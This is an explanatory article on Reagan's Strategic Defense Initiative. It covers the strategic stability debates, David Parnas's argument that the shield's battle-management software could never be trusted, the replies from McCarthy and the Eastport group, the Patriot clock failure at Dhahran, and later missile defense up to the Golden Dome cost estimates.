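# The Strategic Defense Initiative as a Precedent for AI-Dependent Defense and Technical Fixes to AI Risk

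## Reagan's missile shield and the dispute over its stability, 1983–1986

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research program to develop defenses against nuclear ballistic missiles. President Ronald Reagan announced it in a television address on March 23, 1983, and critics soon nicknamed it "Star Wars". It never produced the shield Reagan described, although the Golden Dome program of the 2020s has revived the ambition. Strategists argued over whether a shield would make nuclear war less likely even if it worked, and engineers later argued over whether anyone could trust the software that would run it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite both disputes in arguments about handing defense to machines and about using one technology to counter the dangers of another.

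### Deterrence and the ABM Treaty

By the early 1980s neither superpower could stop the other's missiles. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, puts the arsenals at about 40,000 Soviet and 20,000 American weapons in his memoir *Sword of Heat*. The prevailing theory held that the threat of retaliation kept the peace. In *Address on Defense*, Reagan (1983) defined deterrence as making sure that any would-be attacker "concludes that the risks to him outweigh any potential gains". With nuclear weapons the risk was retaliation, so each side needed enough missiles that those left after a surprise attack could still destroy the attacker's society. Neither side would then have an incentive to strike first, as Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance* explained. This condition was usually called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

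In deterrence theory, a country is discouraged from attacking because its undefended cities are exposed to retaliation. A defense that covers those cities therefore weakens the other side's deterrent, even if the country building it does not intend to attack.

Missile defenses had also fed the arms race. Lakoff and York (1989) recount in *A Shield in Space* that the United States began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile partly in response to Soviet anti-missile sites of the 1960s. The Soviet Union followed, and the number of warheads multiplied. Solly Zuckerman, formerly Britain's chief scientific adviser, recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1986 that President Lyndon Johnson pressed the argument that defenses fed the arms race on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at the 1967 Glassboro summit, and that Kosygin accepted it only gradually.

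In the 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty), the two governments agreed not to defend their national territory against ballistic missiles. Each could build two sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one site. Article V, which would matter a great deal to SDI, banned developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice.

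The Reagan administration thought the Soviet Union had abused the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In *Soviet Strategic Defense Programs* (1985), the Department of Defense and Department of State complained that the United States had shut its only missile defense site while the Soviet Union modernized the one around Moscow, employed more than 10,000 scientists and engineers on lasers, and was building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 750 kilometers from the nearest border. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory. The charge about the radar was correct, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded it in 1989. The lasers were less formidable than they looked. Yonas recounts that the physicist Nikolai Basov closed the main Soviet project after more than a decade, convinced that nobody could shoot down a ballistic missile with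 a laser beam.

### What Reagan asked for and what SDIO planned

Reagan objected to deterrence on moral as much as strategic grounds. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, the closing part of his March address, Reagan (1983) asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He expected the work to take decades, promised to keep the nuclear deterrent in the meantime, and admitted that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. Much of the strategic criticism over the next three years expanded on that admission.

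Reagan had consulted few people. Lakoff and York found that neither the cabinet nor congressional leaders nor the allies had considered the plan. George Ball, a former under secretary of state who attacked it in The New York Review of Books in 1985, reported that the Pentagon's leading expert on missile defense learned of the speech only the day before. Two panels studied the plan after the speech, between June and October 1983. One, under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, examined the technology, and the other, under the strategist Fred Hoffman, examined the policy. In early 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger chose Lieutenant General James Abrahamson to run the new Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO). Yonas remembers a handful of staff in a dilapidated building without air conditioning. Ball put the SDIO's planned budget at $26 billion over five years.

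The program's goal changed over time. Reagan insisted that he meant to protect people, not just missile launchers. Fletcher said in summing up his panel's findings, "There is no such thing as a nuclear umbrella." Hoffman's panel spent most of its effort on partial defenses for missile silos and other military targets. *SDI* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, stated that SDIO had "never embraced the goal of developing a leakproof shield" against an unconstrained Soviet threat. SDIO maintained that Reagan had not embraced it either. SDIO proposed to deploy defenses in three steps, and the Office of Technology Assessment supplied very optimistic dates for them.

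| Deployment | Dates | Purpose | Main weapons and sensors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1995–2000 | Make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out | Small homing rockets on hundreds of satellites; thousands of ground-launched interceptors |
| Second | 2000–2010 | Prevent the destruction of many strategic targets | Particle beams and better sensors to tell warheads from decoys; interceptors for use inside the atmosphere |
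| Third | 2005–2015 | Eliminate the threat from nuclear ballistic missiles | Ground-based lasers aimed by mirrors in space |

Only the last row of the table still includes Reagan's goal, which SDIO hoped to reach with the help of negotiated cuts in missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the first deployment to destroy from a few to "a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads. Weinberger nonetheless kept promising the public a "thoroughly reliable" defense, which differed from the program SDIO was planning.

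### Layered defense

A ballistic missile's flight has three phases, and SDI's designers wanted a separate attempt to stop it in each. A defender gains most in the boost phase, while the rockets are still burning, because one hit destroys every warhead aboard and the hot exhaust makes the missile easy to see. But this phase lasts three to five minutes, and Ball counted about 2,000 Soviet boosters. The weapons also have to be near the missile. An interceptor launched from Alaska would need to climb 1,000 kilometers before it had a line of sight to a Siberian silo, and by then the boost phase would be over. The designers were therefore interested in satellites, with enough in orbit that some would always be above the launch sites.

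In midcourse, while the warheads coast through space, the defender has more time but far more targets, since a single Soviet SS-18 could release ten or more warheads among a hundred or more decoys. In the terminal phase, the atmosphere slows the light decoys and exposes the real warheads, but the defender may have less than a minute left. Ball pointed out that a warhead set to explode on interception could devastate a city from ten miles up.

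Layered defenses are attractive because the effects of the layers multiply. If each of three layers stops 80 percent of the warheads that reach it, then of 1,000 warheads, 200 get past the first layer, 40 past the second and 8 past the third. Eight warheads would still be catastrophic, and the calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. All of them would rely on battle management, the computing that detects an attack, tracks missiles, separates warheads from decoys, assigns weapons to targets and checks the results. A fault there could disable every layer at once, which is one reason the software became a separate dispute.

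### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

If the shield worked at least partly, its effect on the risk of war would depend on crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when war seems near. Arms-race stability means that neither side has reason to answer the other's weapons by building more.

A partial missile shield can protect a country much better if that country strikes first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one has a shield that can stop 300. If the unshielded country fires everything first, 700 warheads get through, far more than it needs to destroy its enemy. If the shielded country strikes first and destroys 800 of its rival's warheads on the ground, its shield can stop all 200 that remain.

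Without the shield, those 200 warheads would have landed, enough to make a first strike suicidal. The rival can calculate that if it waits, it may have no warheads left that can get through, but if it fires first, 700 will arrive. In a crisis it therefore has a reason to fire early, even though it built no shield and may not want war. The shielded side knows this, so it has a reason to fire even earlier.

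Soviet leaders reasoned in much this way. Yonas quotes Yuri Andropov, then in power, calling SDI a plot to disarm the Soviet Union. Weinberger did little to reassure him when he said that an effective system could return the United States to the position it held when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, a remark that Ball singled out.

Giving both countries shields would not necessarily solve the stability problem. Space weapons can destroy satellites well before they are good enough to stop missiles, so each side's space-based defenses would threaten the other's. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that rival shields in space could create "a high premium on striking first". It also found that SDIO and its contractors had not seriously studied what would happen if both sides had them.

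In "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad", published in the journal *International Security* in 1984, the political scientist Charles Glaser extended the argument from poor shields to perfect ones. He doubted that the superpowers would be safer with perfect defenses on both sides than under MAD. When each side has thousands of warheads that can get through, a technical advance by one changes little, because the other can still retaliate many times over. If both had perfect shields, the first country to find a way through could destroy the other without fear of retaliation. Even a small breakthrough would be decisive, so both would have a strong incentive to race for it. Glaser added that removing the nuclear threat could make conventional war between great powers more likely. Western Europeans had the same worry, since they counted on nuclear weapons to deter a larger Soviet army.

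The argument also applied to imperfect defenses and to countries that were not superpowers. Glaser and Fetter (2001) later used similar reasoning about a much smaller American system. They wrote that Russia would expect a limited deployment to grow, and that the system would have to defeat only about 20 single-warhead missiles of intercontinental range from China.

### The Nitze criteria

Paul Nitze, special adviser to Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz on arms control, turned some of these worries into conditions in a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985. A defense had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin", according to Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy. SDIO adopted these requirements, with military effectiveness in place of feasibility.

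Survivability matters for crisis stability because fragile satellites invite an early attack. Cost affects the arms race because an attacker has no reason to keep adding missiles if another interceptor costs less than the warhead or decoy needed to defeat it. If the interceptor costs more, the attacker can always overcome the defense by adding warheads or decoys. According to Ball, the physicist Edward Teller, an enthusiast for missile defense, said the United States might build a rival system called High Frontier for $100 billion and the Soviet Union could "get rid of" it for $10 billion. Henry Kissinger thought SDI unlikely to meet Nitze's criteria.

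Nitze's criteria also left a gap, because the shield in the warhead example could be effective, survivable and cheap to extend and still protect an aggressor. To address this, Nitze proposed making deep cuts in offensive weapons over ten years first, then moving to defenses in a transition agreed with Moscow, and perhaps eventually eliminating all nuclear weapons.

### The supporters' replies

Supporters of partial defense argued that even a leaky shield would create uncertainty for an attacker, because a first strike on missile silos needs precise planning. SDIO proposed to add to this uncertainty by choosing during the battle which targets to defend. The Office of Technology Assessment gave an example of 2,000 warheads aimed at 1,000 targets, with half the targets facing one warhead each and half facing three. A defender with 1,000 perfect interceptors who assigns them at random saves about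 312 targets. A defender who covers the lightly attacked targets first saves all 500 of those and 166 others. The tactic roughly doubles the number of targets saved, provided that the sensors can tell warheads from decoys. It suits missile silos but not cities, because it still gives up a third of the targets, and no government would choose to lose that many cities.

*Keeping the Peace*, a 1988 article in *Reason*, also used uncertainty to answer the first-strike objection. It argued that a shield that stops a quarter of the Soviet missiles would never give American planners the near-certainty that a surprise attack requires. That depends largely on how the shield fails. If the shield in the example always stops 30 percent of the warheads it faces, 140 of the 200 retaliating warheads get through and deterrence holds. If the number of interceptors sets the limit, all 300 are available against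 the weakened retaliation, just as they would be against a full attack, and no warheads get through. A real system would probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and a Soviet planner had good reason to assume the worst.

Fred Iklé, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy until 1988, denied that the existing nuclear balance was stable. In his introduction to *Security Implications of SDI* (1990), edited by Jeffrey Simon, he wrote that retaliation offers no protection against an accidental launch, and that reliance on quick-firing offensive missiles already pressed leaders into irreversible decisions. Defenses could respond to a false warning without killing anyone. He saw the move toward defenses as a gradual one that could improve security at each step. His point about accidents is a strong argument for a small shield but a weaker one for a large shield, because each added interceptor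 brings the shield closer to stopping a retaliation already weakened by a first strike.

A negotiated transition addresses that worry better, as the same arithmetic shows. If the shielded country first cuts its own force to 500 warheads, and these destroy the rival's warheads at the same rate as before, 600 of the rival's warheads survive the first strike and 300 get past the shield, so retaliation remains assured. Defenses could in turn help disarmament, because a few hidden missiles become more valuable as arsenals shrink, and a modest shield reduces what a country could gain by hiding them.

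The transition to defenses was the difficult part. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Nitze's speech reproduces a private note that Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, dictated a week later. Dam said that SDI and deep arms reductions were both "articles of faith with the President" and that the officials left to reconcile them could not confront so basic a question. Moscow was arguing that SDI would force it to build more missiles. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, some Pentagon officials suspected him of wanting to trade the program away. SDIO's own scenario also weakened the offer to manage the transition jointly with the Soviet Union, because American deployments would go ahead even if Moscow refused.

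### Weinberg and the technical fix

Ball accused Reagan of relying on military might and a "technical fix" instead of agreements. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, long the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had popularized the idea in the 1960s, usually calling it a "technological fix". He meant a technology that relieves a social or political problem without first changing behavior or institutions. A safer car, for example, reduces road deaths without making anyone a better driver. Weinberg even offered the hydrogen bomb as something close to a fix for war, since it deterred leaders without making them wiser, and SDI was in that sense a fix for the dangers the bomb had created.

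Lakoff and York called the Strategic Defense Initiative "a classic example of misplaced faith in the promise of technological salvation". They thought it was a fallacy that a technological arms race can have a last move.

Weinberg himself disagreed with them about missile defense. Barkenbus (1985) reports in *Alvin Weinberg and Averting Nuclear War* that he had favored combining defenses with offensive disarmament for 25 years, against the mainstream of American strategic thought. He called the latest version of his proposal a "Defense-Protected Build-down". The shield has a narrower role in this proposal than in Reagan's speech, since it makes cuts less risky but governments still have to agree on them.

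### Sharing, Reykjavik and the Soviet reply

Reagan's own answer to Soviet fears was an offer to share the shield. He told Soviet journalists in 1985 that the United States would not deploy it until it had eliminated its own offensive missiles, and would then make it available to other countries, including the Soviet Union (quoted in Michael Krepon, *SDI RIP*, Arms Control Wonk, 2013). A promise Moscow could rely on would have removed the danger in the warhead example, because a country without missiles cannot launch a first strike from behind its shield. But a later president could break the promise, and anyone who receives the design of a defense also learns how to defeat it. Iklé told Congress that the United States would share the shield when the Soviets agreed to abolish all offensive systems. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, told Reagan that he could not take the offer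 seriously when the United States was unwilling to share even its dairy equipment.

That exchange took place at Reykjavik, Iceland, where the two men met on October 11 and 12, 1986. They came close to agreeing to halve their strategic arsenals, then discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The talks broke down over where the United States could test SDI. Gorbachev wanted to confine work on space-based components to laboratories for ten years. By Yonas's account, Soviet military advisers had told him that American defenses might eventually become 99 percent effective and that a delay would help the Soviets catch up. Reagan asked what difference a laboratory made and said he had promised the American people not to give up SDI. Gorbachev answered that he could not return to Moscow having agreed to tests in space.

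On October 14 Gorbachev promised "an asymmetrical reply" to SDI that would not demand much sacrifice. The Soviet Union did not have to match the shield if it could defeat it more cheaply with countermeasures such as extra warheads and decoys, rockets that burned out before an interceptor could reach them, or weapons against the shield's satellites. Gorbachev was betting that SDI would fail Nitze's test of cost. But his armed forces were already building Polyus, a space-based anti-satellite weapon, under orders that one of its designers remembered as "spare no expense".

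## The dispute over software, 1985–1988

David Parnas resigned from an SDIO advisory panel on June 28, 1985, more than a year before the Reykjavik summit, because he had concluded that nobody could ever trust the software the shield would need. Parnas was an American computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, and SDIO had asked him and eight others to advise it on computing for battle management, at $1,000 a day. He sent SDIO eight short essays explaining his resignation and published them later that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

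Parnas was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military, because he had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft and remained a consultant to the Navy after leaving the panel. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), published in The New York Times, reported that Parnas had helped write the battle program for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft.

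Parnas also wrote in his resignation letter that scientists, whom Reagan had asked to make nuclear weapons obsolete, had a duty to reply that "we have no technological magic that will accomplish that". He expected SDIO to find experts who disagreed, because many saw the program as a "pot of gold" for research or as an exciting puzzle. In his last essay, he rejected the argument that SDI deserved money for the good research it would produce even if no shield resulted.

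### Why small errors can have large effects

Small changes to a bridge usually have small effects. If a beam is slightly thinner than planned, the bridge sags slightly more. The mathematics of such systems is continuous, so an engineer who keeps every part within its normal range can calculate how the whole will behave.

Parnas argued that software gives no such assurance, because a program jumps between separate states and one wrong symbol can put it in a very different state. If a programmer writes "less than" instead of "greater than" in the test for decoys, the program fires at the decoys and lets the warheads pass, rather than becoming slightly less accurate.

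Computer chips also jump between states, but they consist largely of repeated small circuits that engineers can test completely. Software rarely repeats itself in this way, and the number of possible cases soon becomes too large to test. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a calculation by the computer scientist John Shore that checking every possible sum of two eight-digit numbers on a pocket calculator, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

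Programmers therefore test a sample of cases and correct the remaining errors as users find them. Parnas had seen how much military software depended on these corrections. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He believed software became reliable only through such repairs.

### Six properties of the SDI system

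Parnas listed six properties that would make the shield's software harder to get right than earlier military programs:

- The targets would be unknown. Software that aims weapons relies on assumptions about how targets move and how they look to a sensor, and the Soviet Union could change its warheads and decoys on the day of the attack.
- Nobody could predict which components would survive. The attacker would be trying to destroy or jam the sensors, weapons and computers, and the links between them.
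- No realistic test was possible short of a nuclear war. Even minor changes to aircraft software required test flights under conditions close to battle, and errors still appeared in combat.
- There would be no time for repairs. An attack might last only 30 minutes, with little opportunity for people to intervene.
- The computers would have to meet strict deadlines. Programmers usually ensure this by working out the heaviest possible load in advance, but here the load would depend on the attacker.
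- The system would have many changing parts. Its sensors and weapons would each need large programs of their own, and different teams would go on modifying them for years after deployment.

A shield whose performance declined gradually might still be useful despite its errors. Parnas had seen such designs succeed only when engineers knew from experience which failures to expect, the failures were rare and independent of one another, and the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline without lasting harm. He thought SDI met none of these conditions.

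Independence is especially important in a layered defense. Suppose 10,000 warheads face three layers, each of which stops 90 percent of those that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 10 warheads get through. Now add a 5 percent chance that a fault in shared software disables all three layers. The expected number that get through rises to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10,000, or about 510.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent protections at once. Better weapons would barely help, because even if each layer stopped 99 percent of the warheads instead of 90, the shared fault would still add 500 to the expected number getting through. To reduce that 500 to 10, the designers would have to cut the chance of the fault to one in 1,000. Demonstrating such a low rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 realistic trial battles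 without a failure.

Backup copies of a program do not protect against its faults, because a copy fails in the same circumstances as the original. Writing a different program as a backup can introduce new faults. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of the space shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth running a different program in case the four failed. Before one early launch, the fifth computer could not synchronize with the others, so NASA postponed the flight.

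### AI, automatic programming and proof

Parnas wrote separate essays on three technologies that others hoped would rescue the project. In the essay on AI, he distinguished two meanings of the term. One was the use of computers to solve problems that only human intelligence could previously solve. He thought this meaning covered a changing set of problems with no common method. A technique for recognizing speech, for example, was little help in recognizing images.

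The other meaning was rule-based programming, in which programmers study human experts and turn their rules of thumb into software. Parnas objected that such rules tend to be incomplete and inconsistent. Programmers add a rule whenever they meet a case the old ones do not cover, which makes the program's behavior hard to predict. Missile defense also had no experienced experts to study, since none had ever fought a nuclear war. Parnas was objecting to the methods of the 1980s, and trained systems have since reopened the question.

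Automatic programming meant having a computer write the program from a description of what it should do. Parnas thought the phrase had always been a flattering name for programming in a more convenient language. Somebody still had to write the description, and for SDI that meant deciding how the system should treat targets that nobody had seen.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Researchers had verified only fairly small programs, and they had no way to prove that a program would work correctly while its hardware was failing and its sensors were supplying false data. The main difficulty, which a longer proof would not have removed, was that the specification itself could be wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment quoted the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who observed that even perfect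 verification "can only establish that a program meets its specification". Proving that the software correctly applied its rule for identifying decoys would not show that the rule would work on Soviet decoys.

### "Cannot be built" and "can never be trusted"

Parnas argued that nobody could know whether the software would work: "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." He told Mohr that the worst thing was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". This claim was stronger than the one in the New York Times headline, which had him calling the task impossible. He did write that many computer scientists believed such systems could not be built, but taken literally that is difficult to defend, because a program nobody could test might still happen to work.

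This claim was enough to defeat Reagan's purpose. If the United States could not trust its shield, American planners would have to prepare for it to fail, while Soviet planners would still have to prepare for it to work. Both sides would therefore have reason to keep large arsenals.

### Computer scientists organize

Some computer scientists had been making similar arguments for several years. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) to a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where researchers discussed the danger of nuclear war. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, an early computerized air defense system. CPSR modeled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility and used its members' expertise to argue against nuclear weapons. Members debated whether to call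 military computing morally wrong or only technically unsound, and the group's early public arguments were mostly technical.

CPSR opposed the Strategic Computing program before it focused on SDI. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had started that program in 1983 to develop military AI, including a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. DARPA's plan also mentioned missile defense as a task so fast that commanders might have to rely almost entirely on automation. CPSR objected that the software for both programs would probably contain errors.

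In October 1985 CPSR and MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science held a debate at MIT on whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist known for his criticism of AI, argued that nobody could. Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, two members of the panel Parnas had left, argued the other side.

In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a separate campaign asking academics to pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By May 1986 they had collected about 6,500 signatures, some 3,700 of them from professors and senior researchers. The signatures show how unpopular SDI was in university science departments, but they are weak evidence about software, because the pledge also objected that SDI would speed up the arms race.

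### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought that critics such as Parnas were claiming more than computer science could support. In a draft letter dated July 31, McCarthy (1985) wrote that they were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. He proposed that programmers check the software without a war by proving parts of it correct, with computers verifying the proofs, and by simulating battles more complex and demanding than a real attack.

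McCarthy's main example was the telephone network. The official study of the shield's computing had estimated that the shield would need 6 to 10 million instructions. He wrote that AT&T's switching software had 50 million lines and about three times as many interconnections, yet had worked from the moment the company turned it on. The software's size is uncertain, because *Computing for SDI* (1985), a file of his drafts from three days earlier, describes the telephone program as only "about that long", meaning about 10 million instructions.

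One of the two more careful arguments in the same drafts is that "no law of computer science" prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs, although doing so might take great effort and a long time. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could build the system, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody could trust it. Even a simulated battle with more missiles than a real one can include only the countermeasures that its designers have thought of.

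McCarthy also argued that a defense does not have to be perfect to deter an attack. SDIO's planners agreed, and they intended their first deployment only to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, which required much more confidence that it would work.

### The Eastport group's decentralized design

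The panel that Parnas had left, by then known as the Eastport Study Group, published *Summer Study 1985* in December 1985. Its members accepted much of his case. They agreed that the software would contain errors, expected no breakthrough in programming, and did not think that AI, automatic programming or verification would be sufficient. They still concluded that SDI's software was within reach of technology that could be developed in the next several years, if SDIO chose a design that made the programming easier.

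The panel blamed much of the difficulty on SDIO's contractors, who had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an addition that would cost less than 5 percent of the total. They had also assumed close coordination across the whole system. The panel compared its alternative to an army, in which the commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier. Small groups of satellites would track and attack the missiles near them and send only summaries up the chain of command.

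Less coordination would waste some shots, because two satellites might fire at the same missile. The panel estimated from preliminary simulations that satellites choosing their own targets in the boost phase would need only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. It judged that simpler software was worth the extra shots.

Decentralization was also supposed to make testing possible. The United States had never fired all its nuclear missiles at once, but it could test a few and estimate how the rest would perform, because a fault in one missile does not usually disable another. If groups of satellites were equally independent, engineers could test one group and draw conclusions about the whole system.

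This was the best technical reply to Parnas because it directly addressed common-cause failure. It depended on the groups having independent software as well as independent communications. Satellites that ran the same program, or different programs based on the same mistaken idea of a Soviet decoy, would fail together. The Eastport Study Group proposed buying software from different suppliers. It also recommended research into whether programmers working separately tend to make the same mistakes, since such a tendency would undermine the use of different suppliers.

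In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a version of a simple program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor, all working from the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

The 20 percent estimate also covered only the boost phase. In midcourse, the panel still wanted coordination to stop too many warheads from reaching any one area, and it conceded that engineers would have to rely on simulation to test the coordination software. SDIO's plan to choose during the battle which targets to defend needed this kind of coordination.

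### The Office of Technology Assessment's finding

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine the software as part of its study of SDI, whose advisory panel included both Parnas and Seitz. In its 1988 report, the office concluded that there was a "significant probability" that the shield would suffer a catastrophic failure the first time it was used in war. It explained that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously, and it did not calculate a figure. Some press coverage overstated this finding, including the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, which reported that the system "likely would" fail in this way.

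The office defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of expected performance, a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary. Under this definition, a shield designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically only if it destroyed 1,000 or fewer. It could have many errors and let many warheads through without meeting that threshold.

To answer the comparison with the telephone network, the office asked what had made other large systems dependable. It also considered Safeguard, the American missile defense of the 1970s, which was never used in battle.

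| Reason for confidence | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long use under real conditions | Yes | No | No |
| Operating conditions that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that change little | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier systems that engineers understand well | Yes | Yes | No |

The telephone network had developed over about a century, and its engineers could measure the traffic it had to carry. If a new switching center failed, they could route calls around it or put the old equipment back. The software had also worked less smoothly than McCarthy believed. Designers and maintainers of switching systems at AT&T Bell Laboratories had written to Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, even after rigorous tests. They put the initial error rate at about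 one per thousand lines of code.

The office added that the shield might not even pass its peacetime tests. Programmers would have to revise the software whenever the Soviet Union introduced a new countermeasure, so the Soviets would partly control how often it changed. In large programs, revisions eventually introduce errors faster than programmers can remove them.

SDIO officials replied that the software problems were manageable and adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the military had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defense system without testing either as a complete system. The Minuteman comparison is weak for the reason the Eastport group had given, since each missile works largely on its own. Aegis was closer to SDI because it coordinated sensors and weapons against an attack. But it did not have to operate partly in space or during a nuclear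 war, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered its success not yet fully established.

SDIO was relying heavily on simulation. By mid-1987 it had committed $276 million to battle management, including about $78 million for simulated battles and the technology to run them. It had committed $4.6 million to software verification and $3.1 million to making hardware and software tolerate faults.

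The office did think a government might reasonably decide to trust the shield if its main purpose was to deter an attack. Passing every available peacetime test might then be enough, because Soviet planners would be no better able than American ones to predict how the shield would perform. If deterrence held, nobody would ever find out whether the software worked. Relying on this argument is much safer for a country that keeps its own missiles, because a country that had given them up would have nothing to fall back on if the software failed.

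## Missile defense after SDI and the turn to AI, 1989–2026

In 1989, Lakoff and York called SDI an example of "misplaced faith" and predicted that it would not long outlast Reagan in its original form. SDI depended on one president, whereas most large weapons programs are backed by a coalition of military services, contractors and members of Congress.

The program shrank quickly. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush replaced Reagan's goal with a defense against at most 200 warheads, enough for an accidental launch or an attack by a small country. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to defense against short-range missiles. Congress called for a national defense in 1999, but only against limited attacks. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build that defense. Trachtenberg (2025) notes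 in *Defending America* that policy stayed fairly consistent under later presidents, and that the Obama administration still declined to build defenses against Russian or Chinese missiles.

### The failure at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot missile battery was protecting the area but never fired. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time:

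1. The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, then multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.
2. Binary arithmetic cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third exactly. The computer stored the number in 24 bits, which made it too small by about 0.000000095.
3. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second. Multiplying 3.6 million by 0.000000095 gives an error of 0.34 seconds.
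4. After a first detection, the radar looked for the missile only in a narrow window around its predicted position. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in 0.34 seconds, so the window was in the wrong place.
5. The radar found nothing in the window, and the computer dropped the target.

The mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992 that the error would mostly have canceled out if the program had converted every time value the same way. Programmers had made the fault dangerous by adding a more accurate conversion in some places and missing others.

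Patriot's designers had expected it to shoot at aircraft and to run for only a few hours before moving. Israeli users noticed the drift two weeks before the attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock, but when the Army then warned crews about "very long run times," it didn't tell them how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

The correction came too late for the soldiers in the barracks, but it could still protect others. Parnas had described military software that became reliable through such repairs, but a shield against a large nuclear attack might have to work the first time anyone used it.

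### What interceptor tests show

The national system that Bush began deploying in 2004, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each releases a kill vehicle, a small homing craft that destroys a warhead in space by colliding with it. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999. Because the sample is small, this record would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent, if the tests were comparable and independent.

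These tests show that a kill vehicle can find and hit an object in space when engineers have programmed it with information about what it will encounter. They are weaker evidence that it could do so in a battle. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none involved several missiles at once. In every successful test, planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use that difference to tell them apart.

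The Pentagon's testing office still concluded that the complete system had shown it could defend against a few missiles with simple countermeasures. The study group agreed that the system might offer some protection against such an attack, but thought better decoys would quickly exhaust the interceptors, since crews would fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead. At that rate, 44 interceptors are enough for at most 11 objects.

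The benefit of firing interceptors in groups also depends on their failures being independent. If each shot has a 55 percent chance of success, four independent shots will all miss only about 4 percent of the time. But if the system mistakes a decoy for the warhead, all four may hit the decoy. SDI's critics worried about this common-cause failure, and buying more interceptors of the same kind does not remove it.

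### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived the larger ambition in January 2025 with an executive order for what he later called Golden Dome. The order covered ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from countries as strong as Russia and China. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space Virtual Transcript* (2025) lists orbital interceptors able to hit missiles in the boost phase among its main points. Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised a fully operational system before his term ends in January 2029, according to PBS News' *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

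The larger figure in that headline came from the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), which estimated the 20-year cost of a system broadly matching the order. The 7,800 space-based interceptors account for $743 billion, more than three-fifths of the total, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the budget office's acknowledgment that even this system would not be "an impenetrable shield" against a large Russian or Chinese attack.

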